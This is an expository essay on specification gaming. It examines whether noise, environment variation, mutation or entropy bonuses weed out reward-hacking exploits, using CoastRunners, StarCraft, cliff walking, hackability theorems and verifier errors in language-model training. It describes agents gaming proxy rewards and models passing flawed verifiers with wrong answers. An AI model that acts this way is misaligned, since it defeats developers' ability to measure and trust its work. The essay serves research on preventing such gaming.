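# Specification gaming and whether robustness selects against exploits

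## Exploits, intended behaviour and the meanings of robustness

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective without achieving what its designer intended. The term is used mostly in artificial intelligence research, where designers express a task as a number to maximise and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour that increases it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an overview from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it. Many researchers call such behaviour reward hacking. An exploit is a particular strategy of this kind that works through a flaw in the scoring or a bug in the environment. The intended behaviour is the way of doing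 the task that the designer had in mind.

Some exploits depend on exact timing or on a quirk of a simulator, so small perturbations might eliminate them. This depends on the kind of perturbation, how strategies are selected, and how fragile exploits are compared with the behaviour that designers want.

### Proxy reward and true reward

Many of the documented cases come from reinforcement learning, a method in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, usually a neural network, which training adjusts to earn more reward. The score used in training is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. Designers use a proxy because the true reward is often hard to write down, or so rare that an agent would almost never receive it while learning.

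A much-cited example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post about the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim and trained an agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race. Its score was on average 20 percent above that of human players, and higher than anyone can reach by completing the course in the normal way.

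Here the game's score is the proxy reward and success in the race is the true reward. The loop depended on timing, which suggests it was fragile, but the 20 percent figure is an average over play that included the fires and collisions, so the strategy could tolerate some disruption. The post describes the agent on the ordinary course without any deliberate disturbance, so we don't know how much more the loop would have withstood.

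Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let P(π) be the total proxy reward that a policy π can expect to collect, and T(π) the total true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies π and π′ such that

P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′),

so that a change which improves the proxy makes the real outcome worse. Their illustration is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. Suppose the proxy pays only for the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns 1 on the proxy and 1 in truth, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 on the proxy and 2 in truth, and the pair is hackable. A proxy that pays for the attic and the bedroom, and overlooks only the kitchen, is safe: no set of rooms that it ranks higher is truly worth less.

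Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Almost any useful proxy therefore leaves room for reward hacking in principle. The theorem shows that there are two policies for which the proxy prefers the one that is worse under the true reward, but it doesn't show that training will find the worse policy or keep it. Robustness might affect whether training does either.

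*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition than Krakovna and colleagues, who require only a high score without the intended outcome. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than some base policy, which in one of its examples is typical human driving. The boat would count as reward hacking if the base policy usually finishes the race. The Lego arm might not if the base policy moves the arm at random and never stacks anything either.

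### A flawed score or a flawed environment

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes, sorts reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the score is flawed, and the agent maximises it in ways that the scoring rules allow but that miss the underlying goal. In the second, the score may be reasonable, but the environment has a bug or lacks a constraint, and the agent uses this to get around the challenge. Designers usually repair a flawed score by changing what they reward, and a flawed environment by fixing the bug or enforcing the missing rule. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) drew much the same distinction in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, an earlier collection of anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms. They separated misspecified measures of success from what they called "unintended debugging".

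Dharna and colleagues take an example of a flawed score and an example of a flawed environment from experiments on the strategy game StarCraft II. In the first, researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. One race of units regenerates its shields, so the agents repeatedly let the enemies recover and then damaged them again. In other experiments on the same benchmark, the agents learned to run out of the area in which the learning software controlled them. The game's built-in program, a fairly competent player, then took control and fought the battle for them. This looks like a flaw in the environment, and the researchers fixed it by changing how the boundary worked. But Dharna and colleagues point out that the researchers could have penalised the agents for leaving instead, and the same behaviour would then have been classed as a flaw in the score.

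The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task. Rewarding a boat for hitting targets is harmless on a course where targets stay down once hit, and Dharna and colleagues doubt that the boat would have learned to circle forever if the course had had no lagoon or a slightly different layout of targets. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward. They see a simulator bug as fundamentally a false assumption by the designer. When a simulated robot that should have learned to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, the false assumption was about the simulator's physics.

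The distinction still has some use in thinking about robustness. An exploit of a flawed score can rely on the same ordinary game mechanics as the intended behaviour, such as steering and collisions, and a disturbance to those mechanics will hurt both. A bug may require an unusual position or contact to trigger it, which gives some reason to expect bugs to be more delicate. This is only a presumption, since running off the edge of a StarCraft map takes no precision.

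### Shortcuts and welcome surprises

Exploits are easy to confuse with shortcuts. A shortcut is a rule that works in training because it happens to match the goal there, and fails where it no longer matches. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures that followed this pattern. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned the objects' positions and ignored their shapes. Image classifiers that recognise cows by the grass around them fail on a cow at the beach for the same reason.

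Geirhos and colleagues build this failure into their definition of a shortcut. A rule counts as a shortcut only if it passes tests on data like the training data and fails on data that differ systematically, whereas the intended solution passes both. Shortcuts are therefore fragile under environment variation by definition, so their fragility is no evidence about exploits. A strategy is an exploit if it scores highly without doing what the designer intended. When conditions change and a shortcut fails, the measured score drops, which reveals the problem. An exploit can keep scoring well indefinitely, so people discover the problem only when they compare the behaviour with what the designer wanted. Some strategies are both, such as a policy that games one particular level and is useless on every other. The boat's loop, by contrast, would presumably score well on any course with a cluster of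 reappearing targets, provided that the agent had learned to look for one.

Welcome surprises also differ from exploits in that the proxy and the true reward agree. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the professional Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line, a kind of move that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver of DeepMind recalled that shocked Go players wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. Nobody had foreseen the move, but it helped to win the game, which was what the designers wanted and what the score measured.

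Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block and move 37 at opposite ends of a spectrum, but concede that they have no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution. Dharna and colleagues similarly say that optimisation rewards brilliant insights and clever loopholes alike. Noise also seems unable to separate the two according to the designer's opinion of them, because it acts on a strategy's mechanics. If noise does remove exploits and spare intended behaviour, that must be because exploits tend to have more delicate mechanics.

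### Three kinds of disturbance

Robustness means keeping a high score under some disturbance, so a claim about robustness has little meaning unless it specifies the disturbance. The score here is the proxy, because selection acts only on the proxy.

Action noise is random error in carrying out the chosen actions, such as a thumb pressing a button a few hundredths of a second late or a motor turning slightly too far. It leaves the policy and the environment unchanged. Environment variation means changes between episodes in the levels, the physics, the starting positions or the opponents. In CoastRunners it might mean a new course, or targets that take longer to reappear. Parameter perturbation means small changes to the numbers that define the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. Mutation in an evolutionary algorithm has this effect, and researchers can also add noise to the weights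 on purpose. A policy is at a flat maximum if its score falls slowly under such changes, and at a sharp maximum if its score falls quickly. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) connects this difference with how accurate a learned reward is.

A strategy can be robust to one kind of change and not to another. The circling boat could probably still score well after a few late turns, since it did so despite collisions, but it would earn almost nothing in a version of the game where targets did not reappear. Evidence that an exploit tolerates clumsy execution therefore doesn't show that it would work in a different level.

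### What selection means

Selection also takes several forms. In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), the psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that natural selection, the shaping of an individual's behaviour and the evolution of cultures all involve the same kind of causal process, in which the consequences of a trait or an act determine whether it persists. The comparison applies fairly well to digital evolution, reinforcement learning and communities of game players, although different things persist in each.

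In digital evolution, as Lehman and colleagues describe it, a program keeps a population of digital genomes, copies them with random changes and uses a fitness function to decide which ones reproduce. For a walking robot, the fitness function might be the distance it covers before falling, so the controllers that travel farthest become the parents of the next generation. Because the offspring are altered copies, every lineage undergoes parameter perturbation whether or not the experimenter cares about robustness.

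Reinforcement learning can work with a single policy instead of a population. The policy tries actions, and training makes those that led to more reward more likely. The standard objective is expected total reward, which is an average, so a strategy that fails one time in five can still score highest if it gets enough reward the other four times.

Human players select strategies by trying them, watching the results and copying what wins. Professional Go players now study corner openings that AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, worked out by playing against itself. Poker professionals took up very large bets after the program Libratus beat them with such bets in 2017. But people do not always choose the strategy with the best average result. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player of the board game Diplomacy, told Dharna and colleagues that an all-in opening favoured by the program Diplodocus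 would probably improve his average result. He does not play it in full because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. Dharna and colleagues take this as typical of human experts, who often give extra weight to the worst case. People and programs that play the same game can therefore differ in their selection rule, the statistic they use to decide which strategies to keep.

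### Two questions in one

Whether robustness selects against exploits is two questions. The first is whether selection for robustness removes fragile strategies. It does, almost by definition, because a fragile strategy is one whose score falls under the disturbance, and selection discards low scores. But the disturbance has to be present during selection, a better alternative has to be within reach, and the loss has to be large enough to change the ranking. Suppose human players of CoastRunners average 100 points and the looping boat averages 120. If a disturbance doesn't affect the human players' scores, the loop falls behind on average only when it loses more than a sixth of its score. If the disturbance also lowers the human players' scores by a tenth, the loop falls behind only when it loses more than a quarter.

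The other question, whether exploits are more fragile than intended behaviour, can't be settled by definition, and the answer could vary with the task and the disturbance. Intended behaviour can be demanding too. Krakovna and colleagues note that picking up the red block and placing it on the blue one is relatively difficult, and that the arm flipped the red block instead. An unsteady arm would plausibly fail at stacking long before it failed at flipping. Similarly, a boat has to get around the whole course to finish the race, but only has to circle within one lagoon to carry out the exploit.

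There are three positions on this second question. The first is that exploits rely on precise conditions that intended behaviour doesn't need, so noise, variation and selection for reliable performance should remove them. The second is that optimisation favours whatever scores highest, that exploits often score highest, and that further training makes them as reliable as any other skill. The third is that the answer depends on whether a player's best run or its average over many runs counts, and on whether the disturbance breaks the exploit or the intended behaviour.

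## The case that robustness disfavours exploits

An optimiser that works in one fixed environment can use any regularity there, even one that holds only for a single frame or at one friction setting. But designers usually build the intended route to allow for mistakes by players or machines. Racing games, for example, have tracks wider than the car. This is some reason to think exploits are more fragile than intended behaviour.

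### Action noise

Suppose that an exploit pays 120 points and the intended route pays 100. The exploit needs 20 exact actions. Each of them fails with probability e, independently of the others, and a single failure means that the agent earns nothing. Suppose also, for the moment, that errors never harm the intended route. The exploit's expected score is then

120(1 − e)^20.

Without errors, the exploit is 20 points ahead. At an error rate of 0.5 percent it is worth 108.6 points and is still ahead, but at 1 percent it is worth 98.1 and is behind. The two strategies break even at an error rate e of about 0.9 percent, where (1 − e)^20 = 100/120.

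Such a small error rate is enough because the chances multiply. An agent that gets each action right 99 times in 100 completes the whole sequence only about 82 percent of the time. The break-even error rate is lower for longer exploits, and falls below 0.2 percent for one that needs 100 exact actions.

The result also depends on how many points the exploit earns and how many a failed attempt can still earn. If the exploit earned 1,000 points instead of 120, the break-even error rate would rise from 0.9 percent to almost 11 percent. If it earned 120 points but a failed attempt still left time to earn 60, the break-even rate would be about 2 percent.

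### Errors that the objective leaves out

Noise can change which strategy scores best only if the objective counts the noise's effects. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), a standard textbook, illustrates this with a task called cliff walking. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid four squares high and twelve wide, and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between the two corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each ordinary step and 100 for a step into the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps. A route along the top row takes 17 steps.

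While it learns, the agent explores: on one step in ten, it picks one of the four directions at random. Sutton and Barto compare two learning algorithms under this rule. Both estimate Q(s, a), the total reward that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Suppose that the action brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′. The algorithm called SARSA moves its estimate towards

r + Q(s′, a′),

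where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next, even if it is a random one. Q-learning moves its estimate towards

r + max Q(s′, b),

where the maximum is over all the actions b that are available in s′. In other words, Q-learning assumes that the agent will act perfectly from the next step onwards. SARSA's estimates, as the textbook chapter *On-Policy Learning* points out, depend on how the agent is exploring.

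SARSA learns the longer route through the upper part of the grid, and Q-learning learns the route along the edge. A rough calculation shows why SARSA avoids the edge. Ten squares of the short route lie directly above the cliff. On each square the agent has a 2.5 percent chance of taking a random step down, so it falls on about 22 percent of its crossings. Each fall loses 100 points, so the edge route saves 4 steps but loses about 22 points on average.

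The Q-learning agent makes the same random steps and also falls off the cliff. It collects less reward during learning than the SARSA agent, but its estimates are for an agent that never slips, and the edge is the best route for such an agent. Noise during training therefore gives no protection against a delicate strategy if the learning rule leaves that noise out of its estimates. The protection SARSA gives can also be temporary, because its agent ends up on the edge too if the designer gradually reduces exploration to zero.

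Where the noise enters also matters. If the environment itself replaced one action in ten with a random one, as in some Atari experiments, Q-learning would learn to keep away from the cliff too, because its estimates for choosing to go right would include the falls.

The designer wants the agent to reach the goal in few steps, so the route along the edge is not an exploit, but the noise still penalises it.

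### Mutation and flat maxima

Under parameter perturbation by mutation, a genome's success depends on how well its mutants do as well as on its own score. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, describe a strain's growth rate as its copying speed multiplied by the fraction of its copies that are viable. Suppose that each copy carries μ mutations on average, and that a fraction f of mutations are harmful enough to be fatal while the rest have no effect. The chance that a copy escapes all the harmful mutations is e^(−fμ). A strain that would grow at rate g without mutations then grows at the rate

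g·e^(−fμ).

Take a fast strain that would grow at 1.5 without mutations, but for which 80 percent of mutations are harmful, and a slow strain that would grow at 1.0, for which 30 percent are harmful. At half a mutation per copy, the fast strain grows at 1.01 and the slow one at 0.86. At one and a half mutations per copy, the fast strain grows at only 0.45 and the slow one at 0.64. They are equal when

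1.5·e^(−0.8μ) = 1.0·e^(−0.3μ),

so that μ = ln(1.5)/0.5, or about 0.81 mutations per copy.

Biologists picture this as a landscape in which height is copying speed and neighbouring points are genomes that differ by one mutation. The fast strain occupies a high, narrow peak, and mutations push its offspring down the steep sides. The slow strain occupies a lower, broader peak, where most mutants stay near the top. Wilke, Adami and their colleagues called the slow strain's victory "survival of the flattest". In a Caltech news release, Wilke said that "organisms can trade replication speed for robustness against mutations and vice versa".

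They had tested the idea in 2001 on digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves imperfectly and compete for limited resources. From each of 40 ancestors, they started two populations under identical conditions, except that one had four times the mutation rate of the other. After 1,000 generations, the organisms in the populations with the low mutation rate tended to copy themselves faster. The researchers then picked the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed. In all 12, the fast strain copied itself at least 50 percent faster than the slow one, and in two it was more than ten times faster.

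The researchers made each of the 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the fast strain won at low rates, and the slow strain drove it to extinction at high ones. In one pair, plotted by Wilke and Adami, the switch came at a mutation rate of about 1.25. The researchers could predict the switch point by measuring how quickly each strain's average fitness fell as the mutation rate rose.

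This is fairly strong evidence that parameter perturbation can overturn a large advantage in score, at least in digital organisms. Evidence from living things was weaker in 2003, when Wilke and Adami wrote that virologists had not yet clearly shown a slower virus displacing a faster one for this reason.

A robust strain also has to spread from a single slow mutant among faster competitors. Wilke and Adami report a theoretical result that such a mutant has some chance of taking over if, and only if, the strain it would found has the higher growth rate. The mutant's own speed makes little difference. This helps the case against exploits, because a population can move to a flatter peak without first becoming worse on average. But the result applies only once the mutant exists, and the mutant may never appear if the intended behaviour is many mutations away from the exploit.

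Wilke and Adami also say that the organisms in these experiments usually lost speed in becoming robust, and that the change could involve adding redundancy and losing highly optimised functions. In *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms*, Edlund and Adami found that organisms under a high mutation rate changed until, in many cases, up to 30 percent of mutations had no effect. If a robot's controller changed in a similar way, it might lose the finer parts of an intended skill along with any exploits.

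This argument counts against exploits only if they occupy the narrow peaks, and whether they do in language models needs to be tested experimentally. The selection pressure also depends on how the policy learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't make mutated copies of a policy and compare their scores, so this kind of selection is weak or absent unless the designer adds noise to the weights.

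### Variation between trials

The best-known argument about environment variation comes from evolutionary robotics, in which researchers evolve the programs that control robots. It takes a long time to test every candidate on a real robot, so researchers often test them in simulation and transfer the winner to the robot afterwards. Many winners then fail, because the simulation differed from the world in some way that mattered. Researchers call this difference the reality gap. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, proposed that the right kind of random variation would let controllers cross the gap, however inaccurate or incomplete the simulation. The argument runs as follows:

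1. Some features of a simulation correspond to reality, and others are artefacts of how somebody programmed it. A real sensor might return values between 0 and 13 in a certain situation, while the simulated sensor always returns 7. The range is real, but the constant 7 is an artefact.
2. If the artefacts change at random from trial to trial, a controller that depends on them will do well on some trials and badly on others.
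3. A controller's fitness is its average score over several trials, so controllers that do well on every trial will tend to outscore unreliable ones, and selection will favour them.
4. The controllers that evolve to score well on every trial will therefore depend only on features that correspond to reality.
5. The simulation will still get those features slightly wrong. If they also vary a little from trial to trial, selection will favour controllers that can tolerate the inaccuracy.
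6. A controller that scores well reliably in such a simulation should therefore work on the real robot.

Jakobi tried the method on two real robots and reported that the evolved controllers behaved very robustly.

A bug in a simulator is an artefact in this sense, so the argument applies to exploits of flawed environments. A simulated walker that slides along the ground because of an error in the contact physics would lose its advantage if the contact physics changed on every trial. In an earlier version of the paper, Jakobi claimed that reliance on real features was "the only way" for a controller to be reliably fit, but he changed this to "the only practicable way" in the published version. The weaker claim is correct, because the different versions of an artefact might still share something that a controller could use.

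The variation has to come between trials. In earlier experiments by Jakobi and colleagues, the simulation contained more noise than the real world on every trial. Because the extra noise was always present, the controllers evolved to exploit it, and they scored well in simulation but failed badly on the real robot.

Robotics researchers now use a descendant of this method, called domain randomisation. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, write its objective as

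J(π) = E[J(π, ξ)],

where π is the policy, ξ stands for the settings of the simulator, such as masses, friction and delays, and the average is over randomly drawn settings. This is different from training in one simulator with average settings. Suppose that friction varies between 0.3 and 0.7, and that an exploit works only very close to 0.5. In a simulator with friction fixed at the average, the exploit works every time, whereas across the whole range it rarely works. Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, draw the same distinction for simulators that a neural network has learned from experience. They train a controller to do well on average across many different versions of the simulator, and contrast this with training on a single simulator that averages the versions' predictions.

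An exploit can survive even when a policy is judged by its average score over many environments. Suppose that the exploit scores 120 in half of the environments and nothing in the others, while the intended route scores 100 everywhere. A policy that always tries the exploit averages 60 and loses. But if the agent can tell the environments apart, it can use the exploit where it works and take the intended route elsewhere. This policy averages 110, and it is reliable because it never scores below 100. Jakobi's argument does not account for policies of this kind. They might do no harm to a robot's designer, because the real world lacks the simulator's bug and the robot would fall back on the intended behaviour. However, a designer who wanted to remove the exploit altogether would have failed.

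The argument also assumes, as Jakobi does, that the designer has set up the fitness criterion correctly, so that a controller is reliably fit if and only if it can do the task consistently. A flawed score breaks this assumption. When the robot arm described by Krakovna and colleagues flips the Lego block, the block's bottom face is high in every simulation, whatever the friction, and it would be high on a real table too. Domain randomisation is unlikely to help, because its users normally vary the simulator and keep the reward fixed. Wellmer and Kwok stress that the randomisation must not fundamentally change the task, so if the task includes a faulty reward, the fault remains.

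### Rewarding unpredictable actions

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning builds a preference for flexible strategies into the objective. The agent earns a bonus for being unpredictable, so that training maximises the expected total of

r + αH,

where r is the reward at each step, H is the entropy of the policy's choice of action, and α sets the size of the bonus. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices. It is zero if the policy always picks the same action, and highest if all actions are equally likely.

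This objective could disfavour an exploit. Suppose again that the exploit gives a reward of 120 and allows only one action at each of 20 steps. The intended route gives 100 and allows two equally good actions at each step, so there are 2^20, or about a million, ways of following it. In an environment without randomness, the best policy chooses each sequence of actions with a probability proportional to e^(R/α), where R is the sequence's total reward. At α = 1, the policy uses the exploit more than 99 percent of the time. At α = 2, it does so only about 2 percent of the time. The two routes are equally likely at α ≈ 1.44, where the bonus for having a million alternatives offsets the 20-point difference in reward.

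Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that maximum-entropy training guarantees robustness to certain disturbances. They measure robustness by the worst case, in which an imagined adversary sees the policy and then chooses the most damaging change from a permitted set. When the changes are to the reward, the adversary can choose only reward functions that are not too much lower than the original. A policy's score on the maximum-entropy objective then equals the lowest expected reward the adversary can force on it.

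Their main theorem concerns changes to the dynamics, the rules that determine which state follows from an action. To be robust on a positive reward r, the agent has to train on a more pessimistic reward,

(1/T) log r + H[next state],

where T is the number of steps in an episode and the second term is the entropy of what happens after an action. The score on this altered objective sets a lower limit on how badly the policy can do on the original reward when the adversary changes the dynamics. The adversary has a limited budget, which it can spend on large changes in a few states or small changes in many. Eysenbach and Levine also proved that the budget covered by the guarantee is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over an episode. A policy with more ways of acting therefore has a guarantee against larger changes.

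In one of their experiments, a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the most damaging way to move the hole. For small displacements, policies from both ordinary and maximum-entropy training succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time. When the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still solved the task, and neither policy solved it at larger displacements. The ordinary policy always took the same path to the hole, while the maximum-entropy policy had learned many paths.

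Maximum-entropy training is more selective about where a policy acts randomly than adding noise to a finished policy. In a navigation task with penalised regions near the start, the maximum-entropy policy kept its entropy low until it had passed them, then raised it. It could often get around a new obstacle later in the route. Independent noise also helped an ordinary policy get around the obstacle, but sent it into the penalised regions. An exploit that needs exact actions for only a few steps might therefore survive maximum-entropy training, because the policy can be precise during those steps and earn its entropy bonus elsewhere.

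The guarantee has other limits. Eysenbach and Levine found that robustness required a fairly large α. The pessimistic reward can be hard to compute, because it depends on how random the environment is in each state. The guarantee also covers different disturbances from those that engineers commonly use, and the policy may not be robust to the usual ones.

For exploits, the restriction on the reward matters most. Eysenbach and Levine suggest that their result could be useful when a reward function is misspecified, and cite OpenAI's post about the CoastRunners boat. But the guarantee covers only reward functions not much lower than the one used in training. The boat scored highly while earning almost no true reward, so the true reward function would probably fall outside the set. There may also be many ways to circle in a lagoon, and if so, the entropy bonus would favour the exploit.

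### When noise harms the intended route

In the action-noise calculation, errors did not reduce the reward from the intended route. Suppose instead that this route needs 40 exact actions and, like the exploit, yields no reward after a failure. At an error rate of 1 percent, its expected reward is 100(0.99)^40, or 66.9, and the exploit's is 98.1. Noise has increased the exploit's lead from 20 percent to 47 percent.

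What counts is the difference between the two strategies. If the exploit needs n exact actions and the intended route needs m, the intended route wins once the error rate exceeds roughly

ln(120/100)/(n − m),

provided that n is larger than m. Otherwise the exploit wins at every error rate at which either strategy can succeed. The crossover for mutations has the same form: the logarithm of the ratio between the growth rates, divided by the difference between the fractions of harmful mutations. The table applies the calculation to an exploit with 20 exact actions, which is worth 98.1 at a 1 percent error rate.

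| Exact actions in the intended route | Value of the intended route at 1 percent error | Error rate above which the intended route wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.9 percent |
| 10 | 90.4 | 1.8 percent |
| 20 | 81.8 | none |
| 40 | 66.9 | none |

Varying the environment raises the same difficulty, because the intended behaviour also has to work in every version. Jakobi warned that with too much variation, reliably fit controllers fail to evolve. Muratore and colleagues also say that learning fails if the noise is too high, and that randomisation is pointless if it is too low. A designer therefore needs a noise level at which the intended behaviour still works but the exploit fails, and for some tasks there may be no such level.

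A defender of the argument can reply that few tasks require 40 actions in which any error is beyond repair. A driver makes hundreds of small steering errors on a journey and corrects nearly all of them. Jakobi notes that strategies that constantly correct themselves tolerate noise and inaccuracy far better than those that don't. If the intended route loses 1 point for repairing each error, instead of ending at the first one, 40 actions at a 1 percent error rate lose 0.4 points on average. The route then averages 99.6 points, more than the exploit's 98.1.

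This is a good reply when the intended behaviour allows for correction and the exploit does not, as when a glitch works only on one frame and a missed attempt ends the game. But some exploits allow for correction too. If the agent lost 5 points for each failure but could then retry the 20-action exploit, the exploit would be worth about 118.9 at the same error rate. Noise therefore favours whichever strategy loses less reward through mistakes, and a learner can earn more by finding a version of the exploit that it can safely retry.

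## The case that optimisation favours exploits

Training acts only on the proxy reward, so the true reward affects training only as far as the proxy reflects it. One example is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use to train language models on mathematics and programming. An automatic checker, called a verifier, compares the model's answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it doesn't. Moya, Thornley and Lin point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) that the expected reward is therefore the probability of passing, regardless of how that probability divides between correct answers and wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

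Suppose half of a model's answers pass and a fifth of those are wrong, so 40 percent of all its answers are correct. Training then raises the pass rate to 60 percent, but two-fifths of the passing answers are wrong. The reward has gone up, although the share of all answers that are correct has fallen to 36 percent.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues has two trivial exceptions, one where a reward is constant and one where both rewards rank all policies in the same order. An example with three policies is enough to show why other pairs are hackable.

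| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 2 | 1 |
| Excellent | 3 | 3 |

The two rewards rank these three policies in the same order, so choosing among them by proxy cannot lower the true reward. But the agent might also toss a coin before each episode, following the excellent policy on heads and the idle one on tails. This mixture averages 1.5 on both rewards. It beats the decent policy on the proxy (1.5 to 1) but loses to it on the true reward (1.5 to 2), so the pair of rewards is hackable. Any mixture that chooses the excellent policy with a probability between one-third and two-thirds gives the same result. To rule out such mixtures, the proxy would have to place the decent policy two-thirds of the way from the worst to the best, as the true reward does. A proxy that matches the true reward in this way for every policy is the true reward in different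 units.

Skalse and colleagues use this argument for agents that can toss a coin at the start and stick to the result. They need a different proof for agents that choose afresh at every step. In a hallway, for example, an agent that mixes "always go left" with "always go right" at each step will move back and forth instead of picking a direction. The theorem still holds for any set of policies that contains a small region within which all the action probabilities can vary freely. It therefore doesn't help to consider only policies that come close to the highest possible proxy reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain such a region.

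Requiring robustness doesn't avoid the theorem either. Suppose a designer considers only policies whose average proxy reward stays above 90 under a fixed level of action noise. If one policy meets this requirement by some margin, every policy with very slightly different action probabilities also meets it. The set of robust policies therefore contains the kind of region the theorem requires, so it includes a hackable pair except in the trivial cases.

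Skalse and colleagues proved, however, that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies, as in the table before the coin toss. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line. For example, two policies that differ in true reward allow no useful simplification, because a proxy can only rank them correctly, rank them wrongly or treat them as equal. The paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with a learned model of the world, and finds no matching guarantee for finite lists in that setting. Neural network policies choose actions with continuously varying probabilities, so the guarantee for finite lists gives little reassurance in practice.

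The theorem is weaker than it may sound, however. In the table, the excellent policy is best under both rewards, so a learner that fully maximised the proxy would do what the designer wanted. The definition also counts pairs that training is unlikely to encounter. Skalse and colleagues mention a dishwashing robot that would earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward by solving climate change. They suggest a more practical definition would ignore small losses of true reward or weigh each pair by how likely training is to encounter it. *Correlated Proxies* calls the requirement of unhackability clearly too restrictive.

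### How a small advantage compounds

Suppose that an agent chooses between a fixed set of strategies, and that it uses strategy i in a share x_i of episodes. In evolutionary game theory, the replicator equation describes how such shares change under selection:

dx_i/dt = x_i(r_i − r̄),

where r_i is the strategy's expected reward and r̄ is the average over all strategies. A strategy that does better than average grows in proportion to its current share. Natural policy gradient, a training method that measures the size of an update by how much it changes the agent's behaviour, leads to the same equation in this setting.

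Let E be an exploit and H the honest strategy, meaning the intended behaviour. The average cancels out when the two are compared, so the log-odds log(x_E/x_H) grow at the constant rate

r_E − r_H.

An exploit that the agent initially uses in 0.1 percent of episodes has log-odds of about −6.9, which must rise to zero for its share to reach 50 percent. If the exploit succeeds 95 percent of the time and honest work 20 percent, the log-odds rise by 0.75 per unit of time, so this takes about 9 units. If honest work succeeds 90 percent of the time, they rise by 0.05 per unit, and it takes about 138 units. In either case, the exploit's share takes as long to go from 50 to 99.9 percent as it took to go from 0.1 to 50 percent.

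Optimisation favours the exploit here because it is more reliable than honest work, and selecting more strictly for reliability would increase its advantage. Suppose the exploit succeeds on 95 percent of single attempts and honest work succeeds on 90 percent. If the agent earns a reward only by succeeding on three independent attempts in a row, the exploit earns it 86 percent of the time and honest work earns it 73 percent of the time.

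| Success rate of honest work | Time to parity with one attempt | Time to parity when three successes in a row are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 9 | 8 |
| 90 percent | 138 | 54 |
| 98 percent | never | never |

Noise that halves both success rates would only double the first waiting time in the table, from 9 to 18.

Ordinary policy-gradient training is slower to pick up rare strategies. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compared the replicator equation with policy gradient for a softmax policy, the usual kind, which converts a list of scores into probabilities. They found that policy gradient multiplies each update by the current probability of the action. For two strategies, the log-odds then grow at

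2x(1 − x)(r_E − r_H),

where x is the exploit's share, so growth is very slow while x is small. Under the replicator equation, an exploit that starts at one in a million takes only twice as long to reach parity as one that starts at one in a thousand. Under ordinary policy gradient it takes about a thousand times as long.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that ordinary gradient ascent on a mixture of strategies drives the share of every strategy with less than the highest reward towards zero. They also found that if two strategies tie for the highest reward, the one with the larger share pulls further ahead. This helps the intended behaviour when it and the exploit both succeed every time and the exploit starts out rare.

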